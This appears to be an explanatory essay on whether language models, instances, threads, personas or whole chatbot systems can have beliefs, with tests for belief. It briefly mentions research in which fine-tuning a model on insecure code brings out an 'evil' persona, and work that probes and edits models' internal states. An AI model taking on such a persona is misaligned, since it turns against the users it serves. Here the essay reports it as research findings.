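# Do language models believe anything, or only the systems built around them?

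## The parts of a language-model system and what it means to say that it believes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these networks, and users talk about them much as they talk about one another, saying "It knows the population of every city in Europe," "It thinks I live in Leeds," or "It believed me when I said the meeting had moved." Philosophers of mind ask whether such sentences are ever literally true. The answer depends partly on what belief is and partly on what "it" refers to.

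That second issue is easy to miss because people use "language model" for two different things. Strictly, as Murray Shanahan pointed out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the term means a mathematical function, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In everyday use it also means the larger system, so people call ChatGPT a language model when it is an application built around one. The application may search the web, process photographs and keep notes on its users, none of which the function does. So an argument that the function has no beliefs doesn't settle whether the application has any, and we learn little about the function from evidence that the application checks its claims.

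Shanahan, of Imperial College London, did much to set the terms of the debate with *Talking About Large Language Models*. He posted the first version on 7 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch (Tarran, 2022, *LLMs in the news*), and the peer-reviewed version appeared in the February 2024 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Some readers took him to hold that chatbots are *just* predictors of the next word and therefore cannot believe anything. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quoted him as an explicit source of that view and argued against it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (December 2024), Shanahan rejected the reductionist reading and regretted some of his own wording. He explained that his original paper considers a series of increasingly elaborate systems, and that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each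 step.

### From text predictor to answerer

The network does not work on words directly. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, some of them whole words and some of them fragments. For any sequence of tokens the network then computes

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of each possible next token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", to take the example that Millière and Buckner (2026) use in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, "be" might get the highest probability.

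A very large collection of numbers, called weights, determines these probabilities. Each connection between the network's units has one weight, which starts out arbitrary. During training, an algorithm runs the network over a passage of real text, measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next (usually as $-\log P$ of that token), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. It contains no list of sentences to look up. Networks memorise some passages word for word, but as Millière and Buckner note, their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in the training material.

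The context is the input the model receives on a given occasion. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each token's internal representation draw on the other tokens in the context according to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention links "it" to "class". The weights normally stay fixed after training, so information about the world can reach an output only through the weights or through the context, which someone or something has to supply.

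The bare model is the trained network on its own, which only returns probabilities for the next token. To produce a reply, a separate program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. This is called sampling, and some of what users attribute to "the model" comes from this step. Before each draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, $T$. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gives the right answer, "Burundi", a probability of 0.8 and "Tanzania" 0.2. The program will draw "Burundi" about 94% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and about 67% of the time at $T = 2$. The rate of wrong answers rises from roughly one in seventeen to one in three,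 even though the weights and the question are the same. At high temperatures the text can become incoherent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives an example of this from OpenAI's GPT-4o at a temperature of 2.

An outer loop runs around this inner one. It collects the user's message, adds it to the transcript, runs the inner loop to produce a reply, and waits for the next message. A model inside these two loops, with nothing else attached, is a dialogue system. In the simplest arrangement, the program gives the model the whole transcript at every turn, so a reply can depend on something the user typed an hour earlier even though the model's weights haven't changed.

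The loops alone don't make a system good at answering questions. If someone gives a base model the words "What country is to the south of Rwanda?", the most likely continuation may not be an answer, because ordinary prose seldom puts a question next to a full reply without showing who is speaking. Plays and film scripts do put questions and replies side by side, with the speakers labelled, and the training text contains plenty of them. Shanahan describes how designers use this. Before the user's words, the program inserts a passage that the user doesn't see. It introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI Agent" and gives a couple of sample exchanges (what is two plus two, where was Einstein born). The program then adds the user's question under the user's label, followed by the agent's label with nothing after it. The most likely continuation of this document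 is a correct and helpful reply.

Current products use the same device in a more regular form. Developers train the base model further on text laid out as a series of messages, but, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documents one such layout, which puts special markers around each message and labels it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. The system message is the modern hidden prompt. In the format that OpenAI documents for developers, the program converts instructions (such as "Always respond in riddles"), the conversation's start date and descriptions of any available software into tokens for the model. A chatbot that gives today's date correctly may do so because the date was in text the user never saw.

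The network computes probabilities for the user's next line in the same way as for the assistant's. The surrounding program limits it to the assistant's part by stopping generating text at the end of the assistant's message and giving the user a turn. Rethink Priorities points out that designers could instead have the user and the model take turns word by word, and that developers can already insert their own lines under the assistant's label.

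### Five additions

Few of today's widely used chatbots are plain dialogue systems. Designers have extended the plain system in five main ways, which differ considerably in what they physically add.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, people, or a program standing in for them, score the model's outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The model is still a function of the same form, so fine-tuning adds no new part.

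Retrieval adds a collection of documents and a search program. When a question comes in, the program looks for relevant passages and places them in the context, without changing the model's weights.

Tool use adds a program that scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format, carries them out and puts the results back into the context. A request might be for a calculation, a web page or a run of Python code. Some requests, such as one to send an email, change things outside the conversation. Tool use overlaps with retrieval, since researchers often count a web search as a tool. But a search that runs on every question, regardless of what the model has produced, is only retrieval.

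A system with perception can take in more than text. It usually does this through an image encoder, a second network that turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process along with its tokens. Developers have to train the two networks to work together. A robot also has a live camera and motors.

Memory adds a store that outlasts the conversation. A program saves notes or old transcripts and copies some of them into the context when the same person next logs on. The new instance (the model as it runs on the new conversation) can then work from text left by an earlier instance.

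A dialogue system with retrieval, tools, perception or memory attached is an embedded system. In everyday use, all four work by changing what enters the model's context. Only reinforcement fine-tuning is itself a change to the weights.

### Belief, knowledge and figures of speech

In the ordinary sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. If Alice believes that the shop shuts at six, she will say so when asked, and she will hurry if she is on her way there at a quarter to six. She still believes it while she is asleep or thinking about something else. She may be wrong, and if she sees "open until eight" on the shop's door, she will normally change her mind. Philosophers disagree about which of these features make a state a belief and which only tend to accompany one, and much of the dispute about whether machines have beliefs repeats this older disagreement.

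Knowledge requires more than belief. On the usual account, a person knows something only if they believe it, the belief is true, and its truth is not a matter of luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what exactly rules out luck, but here it is enough that knowledge requires belief and that a correct answer alone doesn't prove either.

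"Knowledge" also has a looser sense, in which books and databases contain it. Shanahan accepts that a bare model encodes or stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but he adds that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. Machine-learning papers on the "knowledge" in language models often use this storage sense. A finding that a network has stored a great deal of geography can then be valid without settling whether anything in the system knows any geography.

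People often speak figuratively of devices as having beliefs, and this is mostly harmless. They say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that "my phone thinks we are in the car park". Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called the underlying strategy the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and aims. Everyone can tell that the remark about the phone is shorthand, and the speaker would readily accept "the phone's position estimate is wrong" instead. A literal ascription, by contrast, is a statement that a system believes or knows something, meant as true in the way the same words would be true of a person, and the speaker has no plainer paraphrase to offer.

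This distinction is less clear for chatbots, because people do tell them to try harder, and it sometimes works. People who use the shorthand can then start to expect things of a chatbot without examining those expectations. For example, if I take it as literally true that a chatbot knows the pharmacy is open, I will expect its answer to depend in some way on whether the pharmacy is open.

Some philosophers hold that if treating a system as a believer predicts its behaviour well enough, then it has beliefs and there is no further fact to find. On that view, a successful use of the intentional stance can be a literal ascription of belief. Shanahan borrows the term "intentional stance" from Dennett without adopting the rest of Dennett's philosophy. He explains that when he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for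 what a chatbot says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. This is a claim about how to use a word, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and not a claim that chatbots lack some hidden property. Someone who thinks that there is such a property, and that science might find it inside the network, can agree with nearly all of his practical advice and still think that he has not addressed whether language models have beliefs.

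### Rwanda and the pot

Two of Shanahan's examples make good test cases for any system, because they call for very different things.

In *Talking about large language models*, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Since Bob is often wrong about such things, she asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. She might naturally remark that both of them knew, and Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in the two cases. This stable fact predates the network's training and appears in atlases, encyclopedias and news reports, so training on text can leave the right answer in the weights.

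The other example, from the 2024 clarification, is a pot across the room that may be full of water or empty. A person would walk over, look in and report back, and would then speak and act differently depending on what was there. For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this one. A plain dialogue system can't go and look, and no training text contains the answer, which may change within the minute.

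Suppose the system answers "full" anyway, and the pot is full. The answer is true, but the system would have given it even if the pot had been empty, so it isn't knowledge, whether or not it is a belief. The Rwanda answer is harder to dismiss because it depends indirectly on the geography. People wrote "Burundi" in the training text because Burundi is there, and the network's output depends on what they wrote. Luck is therefore no longer the obvious objection, but it is still disputed whether the system takes anything to be true at all.

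The additions also affect the two examples differently. A retrieved atlas page can correct a wrong answer about Rwanda, but retrieval can't help with the pot unless someone has already looked and written down the result. A photograph would show the water as it was when someone took the picture, whereas a robot with a camera could go and check. A saved note that the pot is full goes out of date as soon as someone empties it, while a note about Burundi can stay accurate for years.

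## Deciding which thing is said to believe

Anyone who wants to test a chatbot for a belief has to say what they are testing. A single reply involves a trained model, some machines in a data centre, a conversation, a character that the text presents, and perhaps a search program or a camera. The model existed before the conversation and is taking part in thousands of others at the same time, while a given machine may have produced only one of the conversation's ten replies. Philosophers call the choice among these candidates the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that even people who regard a chatbot's beliefs as a useful fiction face this problem, because they still have to say which outputs belong to the same fictional believer.

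In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers starts from the user's point of view. He has received hundreds of emails from people convinced that a new entity, which he calls "Aura", emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. He speaks only of "quasi-beliefs", which a thing has if it behaves as though it believed something, and doesn't assume that such an entity has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin list five conditions that he sets for whatever we are talking to. It should process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and form a single system.

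### The model and the machine

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the named model, for three reasons. It is an abstract object, made up of an architecture and a set of numbers, and could exist even if nobody ran it. It does not change during a conversation. Its behaviour also varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

The objection that a model's weights don't change during a conversation is strongest against sentences like "It believed me when I said the meeting had moved." Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the meeting is now on Thursday, while a colleague, in a separate conversation, insists that it is still on Wednesday. Each conversation continues from what its own user said. The weights are the same before and after, so if the model were the believer, it would have to believe both things or neither. The objection that a model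 is too abstract to believe anything is easier to answer, because a defender can say that the believer is all the running copies taken together, rather than the abstract function. How much those copies vary depends on the subject. Copies that play very different characters may all say that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that answer comes from weights they share. The case for saying that the model itself has beliefs is therefore strongest for stable facts, though it is still an open question whether storing a fact amounts to believing it.

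The way companies run their models counts against treating a piece of hardware as the believer, even though hardware is concrete and changes as a conversation proceeds. Companies spread each conversation over many machines (distributed processing). One step often runs across several graphics processors, and successive messages may go to different servers, in Chalmers's example to New York, then Texas, then California. If the believer were a machine, the one that received the news about the meeting would be in New York, and the one that later reminded the user of it would be in California. Each machine also serves many conversations at once (multi-tenancy). The New York server may be writing a villain's speech for one person while explaining tax forms to another, so its outputs are no more consistent than the model's.

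Neither fact holds when someone runs a small model on a laptop for one conversation, because the laptop does all the computation for that conversation and handles no others. But it would be odd if the same conversation had a different sort of believer because it ran in a data centre. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the philosopher Derek Shiller's approach of first finding the relevant pattern of activity, then using it to determine which hardware counts, however scattered that hardware is.

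### Instances and threads

The instance fits that approach. It belongs to one conversation, so it can take in the news about the meeting without affecting anyone else's, and it isn't tied to one server. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells Chalmers's argument that such things are real. An Amazon shopping cart runs on machines around the world, yet you can put a book in it and find the book there later. We count the cart as real even though no single machine holds it. The argument shows that something spread across many machines can exist and persist. It gives no reason to think that such a thing believes anything, since the shopping cart has no beliefs.

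Treating the user's conversation partner as an instance is a problem when a service changes models partway through a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of GPT-5, some versions of which send individual messages to different internal models depending on the prompt. An instance belongs to one model, so a user whose messages went to two models would be talking to two instances in turn. To avoid this, Chalmers proposes the thread, a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another if the service gives it the conversation so far, including the latest input and output, as its context. He likens this succession to memory, and he is also sympathetic to psychological accounts of human identity, on which memories and other mental connections make someone the same person over time.

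Congdon finds the thread roughly right but doubts that it has natural boundaries. He points to mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing component picks which of several sub-networks processes each token. He then imagines two separate models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, writing alternate tokens. He hasn't tried this, but he expects that the text would still be coherent, and he concludes that threads exist only token by token, if at all. But his two cases differ in an important way. Beckmann and Butlin explain that every token in a mixture-of-experts model goes through the same attention layers, so later steps can use the internal results of earlier ones. Two separate models share only the text.

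### Birch's objection and the reply from attention

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that chatbots create a "persisting interlocutor illusion", the false impression that the user is talking to the same thing throughout a conversation. His main concern is consciousness, but the argument also matters for belief, because beliefs normally last. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his example of a conversation whose steps run in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas. Birch allows that something mental might occur within a single run of the network, but he denies that enough carries over to the next step for anyone to be there throughout, because only a written record connects the steps.

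He compares the chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor at every visit. One doctor promises to leave a full transcript for the next, so that the patient will in effect have the same doctor, but no patient would accept this. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* objects that two doctors have different brains and experiences, whereas two copies of a model have identical weights and receive only the transcript. A fair comparison would give the second doctor an exact copy of the first one's brain and history. Keeling and Street make a similar point, but accept that it doesn't cover a switch to a different model.

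Beckmann and Butlin dispute the premise that only text connects the steps. For every token, each attention layer computes keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold the information itself. The program keeps both in a cache. When the network processes a later token, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Their example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which has 80 layers and, by their count, eight attention heads in each. For its prediction at token 101, the model can draw on 100 earlier positions, so the number of separate links is

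$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000.$$

Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about 8.2 million numbers available for one prediction.

All 8.2 million numbers can be computed from the weights and the 100 tokens of text, so the size of that figure proves less than it seems to. When a service moves a conversation to another server, the new server normally recomputes the cache from the transcript. A better argument is that the links can carry a plan that isn't yet in the text. In work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Claude had to find a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before it began the line. Attention carried this plan forward as Claude wrote, so the plan was active after "His hunger", although "rabbit" was not yet in the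 text.

If the same model resumes at that point on a new server, it will rebuild the plan, because the same weights process the same words. A different model might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that Birch underrates the continuity within a conversation while one model is running it, and that Chalmers is wrong to think the subject survives a change of model. On their view, each change of model brings a new mind to the conversation.

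They also edited the cache directly. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious, like Aura. They then shifted the stored keys and values for the assistant's earlier words by about 15% towards its ordinary manner, leaving the transcript unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it shows that stored internal states can affect an answer even when the text stays the same.

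Birch can still say that only text passed between Vancouver and Virginia. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a change of server interrupts one instance or starts a new one that reconstructs its predecessor's history. This makes little difference to the belief about the meeting, and neither does a change of model. The news is written in the transcript, so any competent successor will probably reach a state with much the same content, but plans that were never written down are more likely to be lost.

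### Characters and personas

Keeling and Street reply that Birch looks for the subject in the wrong place. They think the believer is the character, which exists in the exchange between user and model. They argue from interpretationism, the view that a believer is whatever we can predict well enough by treating it as one. From Dennett they take the idea of a real pattern, a regularity that lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. For example, if we suppose that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Thursday, we can predict that it will suggest a Thursday train, which nobody can do by following the model's arithmetic.

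They use a game of Dungeons and Dragons to show that predictive success of this kind is not enough by itself. Callum, who plays a bard, predicts Roberta's moves by asking what her character, the Ruthless Queen, wants. But he could predict them just as well by asking what Roberta wants and how she thinks the Queen would behave, which would also account for what Roberta does when she steps out of character. The two players' minds are enough to explain the game, so there is no need to count their characters as two more.

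A chatbot's character therefore counts as a believer only if there is no Roberta behind it. Keeling and Street argue that there isn't, since several models may contribute to one character, and they cite early evidence that a trained model's output outside the chat format makes no psychological sense. The user isn't inventing the character either, unlike Chuck in the film *Cast Away*, who befriends a volleyball named Wilson. If Chuck and a brother separately guessed at Wilson's thoughts, nothing the ball did would make their guesses agree. But two people who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request soon find out whether they were right, and can correct themselves in the same direction. On this view, the character's continuity comes from how earlier episodes affect later ones. For example, after a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it might apologise profusely at its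 next lapse, whichever model writes the apology.

Keeling and Street argue that interpretationists can plausibly treat a belief as a pattern in the conversation, but they don't try to prove interpretationism. Their account will not satisfy representationalists, who think a belief is an internal state with content and the right causal role, because describing a pattern in the conversation doesn't identify any such state. Keeling and Street also accept that their account has limits even if interpretationism is true. If a user types only "You are a pirate", that instruction may predict the replies as well as any attributed psychology would, and a prompt that suddenly overrides the model's training may replace one character with another.

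Beckmann and Butlin look for characters inside the network. They define a persona as a character with a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. Some of their evidence comes from Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the internal activity for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles in Google's Gemma 2 27B, though it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ones like ghost and demon.

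On the instance-persona view, one of two views that treat a persona as the believer, each believer is a stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active. If the helpful assistant drifts into another persona, Aura, one believer replaces another. This makes each believer more coherent, but Aura would come into existence with access to everything the assistant had taken in. The view also departs from how we usually count people. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, is still considered the same man even though his character changed after an iron rod went through his head.

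On the model-persona view, the believer is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, so one helpful assistant talks to everyone at once. This fits the Rwanda answer. The two colleagues are a harder case, because a single subject would believe both that the meeting is on Thursday and that it is on Wednesday. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the subject would have many branches, and that conflicting beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person's conflicting beliefs at different times. The view also requires personas to have real boundaries inside the network. So far there is partial evidence of this for three personas: the assistant, Aura, and an "evil" persona that emerges when developers train a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code.

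Congdon is more sceptical. He would rather speak of a model's predictions than its beliefs, because its apparent beliefs reverse at once if a user tells it to act as a villain. But a reversed answer is weak evidence of a reversed internal state, since actors can say lines they don't believe. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and Butlin, found that models playing historical figures largely kept their internal representations of what is true, although the "evil" persona altered them more broadly.

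### The whole system and the Chinese Room

None of the candidates so far includes the search program, the camera or the saved notes. The whole system includes them, but it is hard to say where it stops. A search program may reach any page on the web, and nobody thinks the chatbot believes everything on those pages. A product such as ChatGPT also keeps separate notes on many users, so the product as a whole raises the same problem with the two colleagues as the model does. A more workable candidate is one thread together with the tools and notes it can use, though memory that outlasts the conversation would link several threads.

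Philosophers were arguing about parts and wholes long before chatbots. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the papers coming in contain questions and that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle understands none of the Chinese, yet he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

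According to the systems reply, the whole system that answers the questions understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it. The system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. In a chatbot, the processor corresponds to Searle, the weights to the rules, and the transcript to the paper.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His opponents can reply that one brain might support two sets of mental states, and that the English speaker's ignorance doesn't settle what the Chinese speaker understands. Searle had anticipated this reply, and said that the supposed Chinese speaker knows only which shapes follow which, while the English speaker knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He thought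 that insisting the system must still understand assumed the point at issue.

The systems reply is right that a whole may understand something its parts don't, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. But it gives no reason to think that the whole does understand. And if Searle is right that handling symbols by their shape can never produce meaning, attributing beliefs to the thread instead of the model doesn't answer his objection, because both only handle symbols.

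### Naming the subject

The most common mistake is to credit the model with what only the system can do. For example, a chatbot uses a search program to find a pharmacy's page and correctly reports that the pharmacy is open, and someone says that the model knows the opening hours. Without the search, the same model would have to guess. People also make the reverse mistake. They argue that a robot built around a model can't find out that a pot is empty, because the model only computes probabilities for the next token. Or a customer concludes that a model has no information about what lies south of Rwanda because the chatbot says it doesn't know, when the company has told the chatbot to answer only from the product manual.

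A short procedure avoids most of this:

1. State the claim with its content and its time, such as "at ten past three it believed that the meeting was on Thursday".
2. Find out what the answer depended on: the weights, something said earlier, a search result, an image or a saved note. Where possible, remove one of these and ask again.
3. Choose the smallest candidate that includes everything the answer depended on and lasts as long as the claim requires.
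4. Judge that candidate only on evidence about it, and start again if the subject changes.

In the Burundi example, the subject of the belief claim is usually the model or one of its personas. In the meeting example, it is the instance, or the thread if the service switched models and the claim covers both sides of the switch. In the pot example, it is a system with a camera. For "It thinks I live in Leeds", the subject depends on where the chatbot got the information. If the user mentioned Leeds earlier in the conversation, the subject can be just the instance. If the chatbot took it from a saved note, the subject has to include the store where the note is kept.

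## Choosing a standard for belief and turning it into checks

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a meeting is on Thursday, and the chatbot later suggests a Thursday train. Two people can agree that this instance of the chatbot is the right subject to test and still disagree about whether it believes the meeting is on Thursday, because they rely on different accounts of belief. One thinks the sensible suggestion is enough. The other wants to know what happened inside the network, or whether the chatbot could have checked a calendar.

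### Interpretationism and the thermostat

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson judge whether a system has beliefs by whether attributing beliefs to it successfully predicts its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the system's internal workings are not directly relevant on this view.

Robert Stalnaker, quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A single act is therefore not enough to establish what someone believes. Suppose Alice is hurrying towards the shop at a quarter to six. She may want milk and think the shop shuts at six, or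 she may just want some exercise. If she slows down when a neighbour tells her the shop is open until eight, the first explanation becomes more likely.

An explanation that appeals to beliefs also has to help us predict something we couldn't predict without it. In his essay "True Believers" (1981), Dennett noted that we could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and thinks it is already there. But we can predict that the lectern will stay put without attributing any beliefs or desires to it.

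The same essay describes a simple thermostat with a handful of states that we might call beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But very little ties these states to heat. If someone connects the same mechanism to different inputs and outputs, it will regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. When it regulates the tank, the state we read as "the room is too cold" will correspond to a low water level.

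Dennett then enriches the device. He gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold. He makes its vision general-purpose, and lets it buy the boiler's fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather-stripping. With each step, there are fewer other settings in which the same internal workings would do anything useful. Eventually we can't imagine any other setting in which the device would work, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He denies that there is a magic moment when belief begins.

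We can judge a chatbot's additions in the same way, by asking how far each new part narrows down what the system's states could be about. Unlike the thermostat, which has a sensor in the room but almost no internal structure, a language model starts with an enormous amount of internal structure and no sensor. Adding some knowledge of geography therefore makes a big difference to the thermostat but would make very little to the model, while a thermometer would give the model a kind of input it has never had.

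Goldstein and Levinstein see two obstacles to an interpretationist case for chatbots. The first is that a chatbot may only be able to produce text. They don't think this defeats the case, since people now do a great deal in text, and a person whose whole life took place in text could still believe things. The second, which they take more seriously, is instability. If small changes in a question's wording lead to very different behaviour, that behaviour is hard to explain with a single set of beliefs and desires.

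### Beliefs as states inside the system

Representationalists, among them Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that the right behaviour is not enough for belief. Millière and Buckner describe a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as a believer. But it would have a separate stored reply to each question about Rwanda, and no state about Rwanda that it used to answer them all. An interpretationist can answer that nobody could build such a database, so we can learn little from the example about real machines.

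A representationalist has to explain what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Dretske started with information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. No state could then carry false information, yet beliefs can be false. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog. If flies usually cause a certain state in its brain but bees sometimes do too, a theory based on causes alone implies that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog is never mistaken. Many theories therefore add that the state has a function, such as detecting flies, and according to some, a model's training history can provide such a function.

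Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a state can represent something without being a belief. If someone falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant, the belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining the same thing just because it is false. So to show that a network believes Burundi lies south of Rwanda, it isn't enough to show that a state in the network represents this, because the state must also be one that is supposed to be true.

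Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that researchers can test. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief in people don't work on it. One of these is a payment rule. Someone states a probability $x$ for a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is $p$, her expected payment is

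$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-x^2] = 1-p+p^2-(x-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $x = p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents if she says so and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain, so honesty pays. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside the network, often with the help of a probe, a small classifier that they train to pick out a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

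Accuracy means that a probe's readings should mostly match the truth on questions where the model ought to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Davidson likewise thought that we can interpret a stranger only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. We would start with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, and leave monetary policy for later. But accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may be detecting another property that goes along with truth in any list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Once they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

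Coherence means that the extracted beliefs should be roughly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations of sentences. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it has to be one or the other. Coherence isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because many other things are coherent too, including what most Westerners believe.

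Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. In their example, researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards representing the claim as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it used the state.

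Uniformity, the remaining condition, requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. This has more to do with measurement than with belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, and accept that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense.

### Dispositions and the home of the word

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that having a belief, like being an extravert, means being disposed to act and react in a certain pattern, whatever produces the pattern. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel imagines an alien with all the same tendencies and experiences but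 built as differently from us as possible, and suggests that most people would say it finds the dungarees hideous too. Critics reply that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying architecture. He answers that this would give us a science of human or mammal belief, when the question is whether something very different could believe anything.

On this account, talk alone is not enough for belief. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) gives the example of someone who sincerely endorses the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid. To believe it fully, they must also "walk the walk". *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) argues that when people profess racial equality but often act otherwise, it is not quite right to say either that they believe in it or that they don't. This matters for chatbots because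 what they profess is usually the first evidence anyone has about whether they believe something.

His account includes feelings as well as actions, so a system with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case. Anyone who accepts this must first decide whether a chatbot is conscious to decide whether it fully believes something. Interpretationists and representationalists don't have to.

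Shanahan ties the word "belief" to creatures that find things out and act on what they find. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he objects to speaking of a bare model's beliefs because it is completely passive. A dialogue system is less passive, and he thinks the word fits better as designers add image input, then actions such as fetching web pages or running code, and finally a real or virtual body.

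### The five checks

These accounts suggest five checks for a claim that a system believes something: content, guidance, revision, inquiry and persistence.

A system passes the content check if some state or pattern in it is about the matter in question and would be wrong if the facts were different. Accuracy and coherence both count as evidence that it passes. A system fails if its state responds the same way to "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", because the state may be about Paris or familiar wording, but it is not about which city is the capital.

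A system passes the guidance check only if the content affects what the system says and does wherever it is relevant, not just when someone asks about it directly. A chatbot that says the meeting is on Thursday and then books a train for Wednesday fails.

The revision check requires the state to change when good evidence against it arrives. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state that can't do this isn't a belief. A chatbot fails the check if it reads the organiser's message moving the meeting to Friday and keeps planning for Thursday.

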